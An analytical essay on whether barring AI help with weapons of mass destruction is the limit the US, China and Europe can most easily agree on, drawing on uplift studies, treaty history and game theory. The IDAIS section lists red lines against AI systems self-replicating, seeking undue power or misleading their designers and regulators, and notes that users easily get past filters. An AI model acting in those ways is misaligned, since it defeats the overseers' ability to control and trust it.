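# Is help with weapons of mass destruction the AI red line rival powers can most easily agree on?

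## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

In AI policy, a red line is a stated limit that an AI system, its developer or a state must not cross, whatever the benefit. One proposed red line would forbid weapons assistance, which is help from an AI system that makes it materially easier to develop, produce, acquire or use a weapon of mass destruction. These weapons are nuclear, biological and chemical (the abbreviation CBRN adds radiological ones). Most people who argue for this red line have non-state actors in mind, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as a terrorist organisation.

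Many scientists, officials and analysts think rival powers can agree more easily on barring AI from helping with weapons of mass destruction than on any other limit. The strongest version of the claim is that the United States, China and Europe already agree that AI must not help terrorists obtain these weapons, and that no other limit on AI would be easier for them to settle. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), a column that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reprinted from Forbes, comes close to this. It lists four dangers that worry governments on all sides, and says of biological and chemical weapons that "almost no government dissents".

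The people who make the claim give different reasons for it. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, wrote *AI risks from non-state actors* for a collection by American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without authority to commit their governments. Chan argues that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models, and that both countries want to protect their infrastructure and their public from attack. If the two countries set different rules, a terrorist could use models from whichever country had the weaker rules, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, adds a reason that is probably more important: neither country has to hold back its own AI to keep terrorists away from dangerous capabilities.

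In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Knight and Singer (2026) point out that someone could use a model to engineer a pathogen from Dalian, Dallas or Delhi, and that an American or Chinese model could do harm in both countries. They want the two governments to compare how they test models and how they build safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Each government would keep its specific methods to itself, and the essay does not ask for a treaty.

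A week before Trump and Xi met in May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, urged Washington to seek common ground with China on keeping AI models from helping bad actors acquire biological or chemical weapons. They were responding to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that its developer, Anthropic, withheld it from the public. Another reason they gave was that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do.

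The claim also has some less likely supporters. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he sees "some chance of achieving global restraint" on bioweapons because even "dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, likewise said in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks* that a biological weapon that a non-state actor made with AI could be catastrophic for both the United States and China.

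### Three claims in one

These writers defend different parts of a three-part claim: the powers share an interest in the limit, they have agreed on it, and they agree on it more than on any other limit. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Two governments may share an interest in preventing an attack and still sign no agreement, because neither trusts the other or because each prefers to deal with the danger alone. Chan proposes common guidelines on what models may output, an exchange of information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency line between the capitals. The proposal implies that these measures do not exist yet. Signing an agreement would not prove a shared interest either, since a government can sign a statement about terrorism for the sake of goodwill, whatever it privately thinks of the danger.

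How much the powers agree on weapons assistance is a separate question from whether they find it easier to agree on than other limits. They might agree on it more than on anything else and still have agreed on very little, or agree on it wholeheartedly and find some other limit easier. Even sympathetic writers differ on the comparison. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls misuse by non-state actors the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then suggests that the easiest place to show goodwill may be AI's effects on children, jobs and schooling. Those are topics for cooperation and not limits on what AI may do, so the remark does not refute the claim, but it does show that the clearest opportunity to cooperate may not be the easiest.

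In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) make a more directly competing claim. The three American policy specialists travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to argue that the common cause of the United States and China is loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and autonomous for people to oversee and correct. The GCSP column finds shared concern about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and uncontrollable systems. This is evidence of a shared interest, but little evidence that any one of the four would be easiest to agree on.

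### What states have already promised

Any agreement on AI would add to existing treaties on the weapons themselves. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The convention has no inspectorate, and Michael O'Hanlon, who answers Chan in the Brookings collection, notes that a way to verify it has been hard to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks, and an international body carries out inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China and the United States, and commits its other parties to forgo nuclear weapons.

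The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals mainly with states, as Zheng notes in the same collection, though the export controls and security rules that developed around it also kept terrorists away from nuclear technology. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) addresses terrorists directly. It requires every member state to refuse support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against their efforts.

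None of these texts mentions AI, but Resolution 1540 already legally requires the United States, China and the members of the European Union to keep these weapons from terrorists. A new declaration that only repeated that duty with the word "AI" added would change little, far less than a rule on what a model must refuse or what a developer must test before release.

### Why biology worries experts most

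AI does not help equally with all three kinds of weapon. Researchers measure this help as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the task sets, the researchers also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

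Laboratory work differs from answering questions on a screen because much of the skill is practical and hard to write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of novices in a real laboratory. Novices with language models did not complete the whole sequence of tasks significantly more often than those with only the internet. This is the best evidence against alarm, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and their successors are much stronger.

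The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models could give such help, so the companies were acting as a precaution while the question remained open.

Amodei argues that help to novices is especially troubling because the people able to make a biological weapon have until now mostly been highly trained, with careers and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill at random. A model that coaches an untrained person through each step, and helps when something goes wrong, would give this ability to people who do want to kill at random but have rarely had the means. He thinks the best objection is that the work might take months, and most disturbed individuals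 may lack the patience for it. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since organised terrorists have shown plenty of patience and a single success would be enough.

Building a nuclear weapon requires nuclear material, which advice cannot supply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) draws on meetings between the Forum, an association of AI companies, and nuclear security specialists. The specialists repeatedly ranked the theft of nuclear material, in a form and quantity usable for a device, among the gravest outcomes. The Forum concluded that work on AI risk should concentrate on the physical and computer security of nuclear sites. States can guard and count nuclear material, but biology has no equally good point of control because, as O'Hanlon points out, laboratories and computers lack the large and distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier.

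So a pledge that names all three kinds of weapon would matter most for biological weapons, and somewhat for chemical ones. Chan's proposed guidelines for models cover cyber, chemical and biological uses, but not nuclear ones. If rival powers ruled out only nuclear help, their agreement would cover the area where AI, for now, seems to change least.

### A test in four steps

Commentators count very different things as agreement, including a minister's remark, a summit communiqué, a national standard and a company's decision to filter requests. Four questions distinguish them.

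1. Has a power said it alone?
2. Have rivals signed the same text?
3. Has each made it a duty at home?
4. Has anyone acted differently because of it?

After the May 2026 summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models from non-state actors. That was a statement by one power alone. The wording on non-state actors from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul is a shared text, so what matters is which countries signed it. A duty at home means a law, a regulation or a standard with some consequence for a developer who ignores it. Changed conduct means, for instance, that a developer delays a model, pays for a filter or withholds a capability it would otherwise have released.

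The steps need not come in that order. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, develop this idea. The two sides would share their methods for finding and reducing risks, but neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Two countries could then impose similar duties on their developers without signing an agreement.

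In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a different red line from the one on weapons assistance. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side had its own reasons for that policy, and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This is a declaratory agreement, a shared statement that doesn't require any party to act differently than it otherwise would. A substantive agreement changes what a party does and requires it to give something up.

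### Why keeping a promise may prove little

The words "because of it" make the fourth question hard to answer. Political scientists ran into the same difficulty with treaties in the 1990s. One group, which its critics named the managerial school, had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violators. The group concluded that enforcement matters little and that talks, technical help and openness can deal with most lapses. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states mostly comply but rejected the group's conclusion.

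Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts and is delighted to find no more than in a richer district, even though her orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so a record of full compliance may mean only that the treaty was easy to keep.

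Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far a state's conduct under the treaty has to differ from what it would otherwise have chosen. If a state would have set a tariff of *b* on its own and the treaty allows only *t*, the depth is *b* − *t*. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreed cut gets larger. A threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain a cut much above 37 per cent.

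Rival powers have made several easy arms control agreements. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had already started. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly.

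The argument has limits, which Downs and colleagues mostly concede. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so every estimate of a treaty's depth is rough. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without them. A shallow agreement can still be useful. Downs and colleagues also write that the argument "fizzles" if states seldom have much to gain by cheating.

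That last concession matters for AI and weapons. If no government gains when terrorists obtain a biological weapon, governments may have no reason to cheat, and a shallow agreement could be enough. But a government can fully share the aim of preventing this and still object to the means. Almost all of China's models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify them and that the maker cannot recall them. A rule against releasing the riskiest of these would require a real sacrifice from China. It would also conflict with American policy, since Washington encourages American open models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to use the talks to press China on open models. That may well be sensible diplomacy, but it leaves out one of the deepest commitments the two countries could make.

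## Why would rivals agree on this, and when would they keep to it?

A government that cares only about its own safety and standing, and has no goodwill towards its rivals, would arguably still want AI models to refuse to help outsiders with weapons of mass destruction. This argument is strong when the outsider is a terrorist who wants to spread a contagious disease, but much weaker when it is a friendly state that wants a nuclear bomb.

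### The argument from interests

Every major power is a possible victim. Terrorists have killed large numbers of people in New York, Madrid, Moscow and Kunming, and none of the four national governments can assume that an attack with a worse weapon would hit another country instead. The risk may still be unequal, and a government that expects terrorists to target its rival has less reason to pay for protection.

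Contagion partly closes that gap. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on the response to COVID-19, starts from the fact that an outbreak anywhere puts every other country at risk, so one government's lapse harms all the rest. A government that thought itself an unlikely target would still have to expect deaths at home from an engineered epidemic. But this holds only for agents that spread from person to person. Anthrax and nerve agents do not, so a government that felt safe from attack could feel safe from them too.

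Rival powers also seem to have nothing to gain from terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Governments do arm groups that fight their rivals, as both superpowers did throughout the Cold War. But a government wants some influence over the groups it arms, and it would have little over one with a nuclear weapon or a pathogen that could cause an epidemic.

The established nuclear powers also have a privilege to protect. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* points out that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold the permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. Each new nuclear power weakens that advantage. But this is mainly a reason to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, and it hardly applies to biological weapons, which give no state a recognised rank.

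Finally, a ban on helping outsiders does not restrict a power's own forces. In 2004, Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540, which set binding duties to keep these weapons from terrorists. The United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004) reports that Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said in his speech on the resolution that his country would accept no inspection of its nuclear sites and would go on developing its own weapons.

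The burden falls instead on AI companies, which pay for safeguards and may lose customers, and on biologists, who find that a cautious model refuses legitimate questions. Joint work adds further burdens. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reasons why a government might hold back: safety research can improve a rival's capabilities, and a shared project may require each side to disclose sensitive information. Disclosure is a serious problem for tests of weapons assistance, because whoever writes a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to know which steps are hard and how people get past them. Rivals can therefore agree on the limit much more easily than they can enforce it together.

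### When the proliferator is an ally

Pledges about AI often mention "proliferators" alongside terrorists. That word includes states, and rival powers' interests diverge over those. Russia was once a leading partner in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and in sanctions against North Korea. According to the Quincy Institute, its support faltered after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia began to rely on arms from Iran and North Korea. China has long feared that heavy pressure on North Korea could destabilise the regime and send refugees across the border, and since 2018 it has pressed for sanctions relief.

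In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Two years after the panel closed, Japan, South Korea and six Security Council members other than Russia and China asked the Council to discuss North Korea's continuing violations (Security Council Report, *DPRK (North Korea)*, 2026).

American conduct has had the same flaw. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan all developed nuclear weapons while they had informal ties to Washington, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration went easy on Pakistan because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. A power can want proliferation to stop and still make an exception for a proliferator it needs. A pledge to keep AI from helping terrorists therefore has a firmer basis than a pledge to keep it from helping states, even when both appear in the same sentence.

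### Only as safe as the least guarded model

Even where rivals' interests match, no power can protect itself alone, because of the "safety arbitrage" that worries Chan. Economists have studied the same problem from the perspective of the people who want protection.

Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up, so that the total is *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) works out what happens under other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, *X* is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, *X* is the largest, so a single success serves everybody. A vaccine against an engineered virus would be close to a best-shot good. Keeping dangerous AI help out of reach is close to a weakest-link good, because the least guarded capable model sets the level of protection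 for everyone.

Hirshleifer's result is encouraging. With an ordinary public good, each person is tempted to let the others contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who gives less than the rest lowers the total and suffers for it, so people under-contribute by much less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules in the laboratory and strongly confirmed the theory. However, its players moved in sequence, and rival governments seldom see what the other side has done before they choose.

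*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that a player's best reply in a game with this rule is to match the lowest contribution anyone else makes, because giving more is a waste. A power that follows this logic will be careful when the others are, but will slack if one of them does.

The eradication of smallpox is the best-known weakest-link success, but it nearly failed. One infected country could reinfect its neighbours. *Rethinking malaria*, a comparison of disease programmes, lists strong backing from both the United States and the Soviet Union among the reasons the campaign survived. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) reports that the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to one, and that theory suggested no country should have tried to free ride. Even so, raising the money was difficult, and some countries could not eliminate the disease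 without help. After a 1960 conference urged all countries to act together, Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, another study of the campaign, says that dedicated funding, which began in 1967, helped bring countries into the campaign.

Controlling AI is easier than eradicating smallpox in one way, because only models capable enough to give real help with weapons need controlling. For now, American and Chinese laboratories make nearly all of these models, so two governments could restrict most of them. But the number of such models will grow as they become cheaper to build. Failures are also harder to reverse with AI, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, while a country that lets smallpox back in can stamp it out again. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect developers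 to release highly capable models openly if governments leave the industry mostly alone, and warn that this would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, including those who want biological weapons.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented only to show how the incentives fit together. Suppose each of two powers would lose 1,000 units if an attack occurred. The probability of an attack in a given period is 10 per cent if any capable unguarded model exists and 2 per cent if none does. A power gives up 30 units to adopt safeguards.

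If both powers guard their models, each expects to lose 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 to attacks and spends 30 on safeguards, for a payoff of −50. If neither does, each expects to lose 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, for a payoff of −100. A power that guards alone spends 30 and still expects to lose 100 because its rival's model is unguarded, so its payoff is −130. The first figure in each pair in the table is power A's payoff.

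| | B guards | B does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| **A guards** | −50, −50 | −130, −100 |
| **A does not guard** | −100, −130 | −100, −100 |

A power does best by guarding if it expects its rival to guard (−50 rather than −100), and by saving its money if it expects its rival not to (−100 rather than −130). It is therefore stable for both to guard or for neither to, because neither power can do better by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on whether they trust each other to guard.

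Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to a race for superintelligence and contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Robert Jervis made a similar point about arms in 1978. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarizes it, a state may prefer restraint as long as it expects restraint from others, but still find it hard to promise its own restraint credibly.

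Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how risks combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares two versions of a game in which rivals choose whether to set off a process of AI improving itself. The game can be a prisoner's dilemma when each reckless player adds a separate portion of risk, but it can become a stag hunt when one reckless player already brings all the risk and a second adds none. Unguarded models fit the second version if terrorists need only one. However, rivals can avoid starting self-improvement by doing nothing, while developers have to build safeguards and pay for them, so in the weapons case inaction leads to the bad outcome.

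Suppose a power thinks its rival will guard with probability *q*. Guarding then yields −50*q* − 130(1 − *q*), or −130 + 80*q*, and not guarding yields −100. Guarding is the better choice when *q* is above 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. This threshold is low enough that two powers would both guard if each thought the other about as likely as not to do so.

Now suppose that unguarded models win customers from a rival whose models refuse more requests or arrive later. A power receives this gain, *g*, only when it leaves its own models unguarded while its rival guards, so its payoff in that case is −100 + *g*. If *g* is above 50, this is better than the −50 from mutual restraint, and a power does better by not guarding even when its rival is certain to guard. Not guarding was already the better reply to an unguarded rival, so it is now better in every case. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma,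 and both powers end up at −100 although both would prefer −50.

Smaller gains also raise the confidence a power needs, to 30/(80 − *g*), which is 50 per cent when *g* is 20 and 75 per cent when *g* is 40. They make promises less believable too. When *g* is zero, a power that means to leave its models unguarded gets −100 whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to mislead the rival. When *g* is above zero, that power does better if the rival guards, so it has a motive to promise restraint falsely.

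On this view, joint statements are more useful than people usually assume. A statement may be enough to change conduct when little money is at stake, because each side only needs a fair expectation of what the other will do, but it does very little when a lot is at stake. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a review of the economics of disease, finds a similar divide. Some diseases persist only because each country doubts that the others will act, and assurance would be enough to fix that. For other diseases, the last infected country would be better off leaving the disease alone, and only rewards or penalties would get it to act.

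The size of *g* probably varies a lot from one safeguard to another. Few paying customers want help with a nerve agent, so a developer loses little by training a model to refuse. It could lose more by withholding the model's weights. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China's developers chose openness to embed their models widely at home and abroad, and that China would treat pressure to change this as a backdoor attempt to restrain its competitiveness. The same red line can therefore pose a mild problem of trust when it requires refusals and a hard problem of temptation when it restricts open releases.

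The threshold of 50 is the 80 that safeguards save each power when both guard, minus the 30 they cost, so it also depends on how dangerous the powers believe AI to be. If a government thinks unguarded models raise the probability of attack only from 2 to 4 per cent, safeguards would save it 20 and cost it 30, and it would not guard even with a perfectly reliable partner. A power that expects to lose only 300 in an attack would not guard either, since safeguards would save it just 24. Evidence about how much AI helps attackers therefore matters to diplomacy, as does any power's belief that terrorists mainly threaten other countries.

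The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that every attacker can find the least guarded model and has the equipment to run it. If one power's safeguards cut the probability from 10 to 6 per cent on their own, guarding alone yields −60 − 30 = −90, which is better than −100. With *g* at zero, each power would then guard whatever the other did. The parallel approach that Sheehan and others favour works best in this situation. If terrorists can easily switch models, it works only as long as each side expects the other to do the same.

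### The superpowers and other countries' bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, during their own arms race. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe this as collusion. They argue that the superpowers coerced a few states into compliance, and could do this because most others complied willingly in return for benefits. One of those benefits was protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that a country could give up the idea of its own bomb if it was sure that its superpower would defend it. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in an ISSF review forum, gives more importance to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the strategic parity that the two superpowers were reaching.

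The cooperation went well beyond the text. In War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, the nonproliferation scholars William Potter and Sarah Bidgood describe what followed India's nuclear test in 1974. Henry Kissinger worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed for stricter export controls, and his staff suggested bringing in Moscow first. A senior American official observed that Soviet export policy was at least as strict as American policy in every respect. The result was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In a separate essay, Bidgood notes that Washington and Moscow usually took the same side in the group's early meetings, and did so more often than Washington and some of its allies, including France and West Germany. Those allies had reactors to sell, so they had a larger *g* in the invented game, and that mattered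 more than which side of the Cold War they were on.

In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Sharing this probably put a Soviet spy at risk, and the United States strained its relations with South Africa by acting on it. Western pressure stopped the test, but South Africa still wanted the bomb and went on to build six. Still, both powers had accepted some risk or harm to cooperate, which is the mark of a substantive agreement. For much of the Carter and Reagan years, Soviet and American officials met every six months to discuss proliferation, and they continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

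Agreement between rivals did not always produce a treaty. American and Soviet negotiators spent two years on a joint draft treaty against radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Other governments wanted a broader treaty or doubted that this one added much to disarmament, and the draft dropped off the agenda in the 1990s. Potter and Bidgood think the talks still helped other negotiations by bringing officials together.

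More than thirty countries have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason for that difference, but it is the best evidence that bitter rivals can enforce a limit on third parties for decades.

### The Soviet programme behind the convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a much more discouraging precedent, and it concerns the weapons that matter most here. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain proposed a treaty with on-site verification. Leitenberg (2014) told the United States Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision, along with a ban on research. The Soviet Union signed the convention on 10 April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a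 massive expansion of their own programme.

That programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain, and over the next two years American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let outsiders into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

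Moscow may have violated the convention out of distrust or temptation. From 1965 American agencies fed the Soviets false information about American weapons research, and after November 1969 a double agent told them that a secret American programme continued. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that a false belief about American anthrax seems to have led Moscow to make more of its own, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

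Both statements can be true, since false reports could have enlarged one branch of a programme that would have existed anyway. If Leitenberg is right about the decision itself, more reassurance from Washington would have achieved little. The Soviet leadership wanted the weapons, and without inspections it could expect to get away with having them.

He also testified that virtually no proliferation seems to have come out of the Soviet programme, and that Western money helped convert many of its facilities to civilian work. So a government that lied for decades about its own biological weapons apparently did not pass them to others. A rule against arming terrorists would have required much less of Moscow than the convention did, because the convention required it to give up something it valued.

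### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 is the closest precedent for an AI red line because it has nearly the same aim. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, George W. Bush called for it at the United Nations in 2003, and the five permanent members of the Security Council discussed an American draft for months before sharing it with the other members. The Council adopted it by fifteen votes to none on 28 April 2004, and the official voting record shows all five permanent members in favour.

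The speeches after the vote suggest why agreement was so easy. The French ambassador said that the resolution filled a gap in the existing regime, and the American said that it did not change that regime. The Chinese ambassador stressed peaceful means and help for developing countries. The resolution requires each state to adopt "appropriate effective laws" but lets it decide the details. The great powers already had export controls and laws against terrorism, so most of the new work fell to other countries.

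States have done some of that work. The resolution asked them to report on their measures within six months. By March 2026, nearly twenty-two years later, 185 had filed a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). In Southeast Asia, six of ASEAN's eleven members have passed export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026) from UNODA, the UN disarmament office. It is hard to know how many would have done so without the resolution. UNODA also found that Council members still worry about uneven capacity and limited technical help, especially in developing countries.

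The committee that oversees the resolution can advise and assist, but its members have to agree on what it does. Proposals from its group of experts need approval under a procedure that lets a single member object. Russia wants the experts under strict direction, while the United States wants them to have more freedom. The United States has also complained that one member's objections kept the experts away from regional meetings. In March 2026, three of the group's nine posts were vacant. Speakers at a briefing in August 2025 called for an end to the political deadlock in the committee, according to United Nations records. The committee's first guide to export controls came out more than twenty years after the resolution, and it is voluntary. Still, all fifteen members of the Council reaffirmed the resolution's importance in March 2026.

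The permanent members of the Security Council have kept the wording of their joint commitments intact but let their work together suffer whenever they quarrelled. A future AI pledge could easily suffer too if it relied on a joint committee. National laws would be less vulnerable, since they stay in force during a dispute at the UN.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summits had less legal force than Resolution 1540 but got quicker results. Leaders and ministers from about fifty countries met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Their joint statements weren't binding, but leaders came under pressure to bring a specific promise from their own country, which diplomats called a "house gift", and at the next summit everyone could ask whether the country had kept it.

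Chile gave up its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, just before the first summit, and Ukraine gave up its stock in 2012. More than a dozen countries had got rid of theirs by 2016. The United States helped pay for removals, and Russia took back much of the fuel the Soviet Union had supplied. China attended all four summits. Russia stayed away from the last one, two years after it annexed Crimea, but some joint work on reducing the use of this uranium continued. *End of an Era* (Potter and Bidgood, 2021) includes a chapter by Noah Mayhew on why that work endured.

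The summits changed what governments did largely because removals of uranium were paid for and easy to see. A shipment of uranium is hard to fake, and a country that had given it up could not quietly get it back. Paying for removals also dealt with a problem that nearly held up the smallpox campaign, which is that the countries with the weakest protection are often the least able or willing to improve it. Governments had to make a real effort, but none had to give up a weapon, and most had little to gain by cheating.

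Fear can persuade governments to accept more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities because they considered the danger of nuclear war unacceptable. Finke expects that states would comply with an agreement to limit AI mainly to protect their reputations, unless they could stop each other's development by force or by technical control. But a government risks its reputation only if others can find out that it broke the agreement. The Soviet leadership relied on secrecy to keep its programme going for almost two decades.

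Safeguards on publicly available AI models are easier to check than a hidden laboratory. Specialists in Washington can ask a Chinese model for dangerous help and see whether it refuses, and specialists in Beijing can do the same with any American model they can access. Neither side needs the other's permission, so each can form the expectation about its rival that the invented game depends on. They cannot test models that companies or armies keep private, so checking a promise about those would require inspections of a kind that no power has yet offered.

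## What have scientists and unofficial dialogues agreed?

Since 2023, scientists and former officials from rival countries have signed several joint texts about AI and weapons. None of the signatories could commit a government, so these texts don't meet the second step of the test, which requires the powers themselves to sign the same words. But the signatories went into more detail than ministers usually do, and the details of a red line tend to be hard to agree on.

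### Five red lines from Beijing

The best-known series of meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first one at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Russell's research centre, CHAI, released the joint statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The participants wrote that advanced systems "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction", and that users could easily get past the existing filters. They wanted governments to define red lines, though they did not yet propose specific ones, and to make sure that developers could quickly shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies.

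They proposed five when they met in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons convention;
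- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Only the weapons line deals mainly with what people might do with AI. The other four concern systems that act on their own, and even the cyberattack line does not cover attacks that people carry out with a model's help. In 2024, then, these scientists worried mostly about loss of control. They included help with weapons in a list that they did not rank or consider complete.

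### How to read the weapons line

The word "substantially" allows some help, which is unavoidable because a model that teaches chemistry will occasionally teach it to someone dangerous. But the signatories did not say how much help is too much, or what to compare it with. A developer could claim that its model does not cross the line by citing the laboratory trial of novices, where AI made no significant difference to whether they finished the whole sequence of tasks. A critic could dispute this with the computer-based tests by Zhang and colleagues, where AI helped novices a great deal. The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but they cannot meet it without a defined limit.

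"Design" covers only part of the help a model could give. Someone who wants a nuclear bomb lacks nuclear material more than a design, and someone who wants to grow a pathogen may have the design and still fail in the laboratory. Read strictly, this half of the sentence would let a model coach a novice through the practical work. The reference to the conventions may be there to fill that gap, because they ban making and stockpiling the weapons as well as developing them. An AI system cannot join or violate a convention as a state can, so the signatories presumably meant that no system should help anyone do what the conventions forbid. That reading has the advantage of familiar exceptions, since the Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous agents for protective and peaceful purposes, such as vaccines. The sentence names no treaty on nuclear weapons, perhaps because the Non-Proliferation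 Treaty lets five states keep them.

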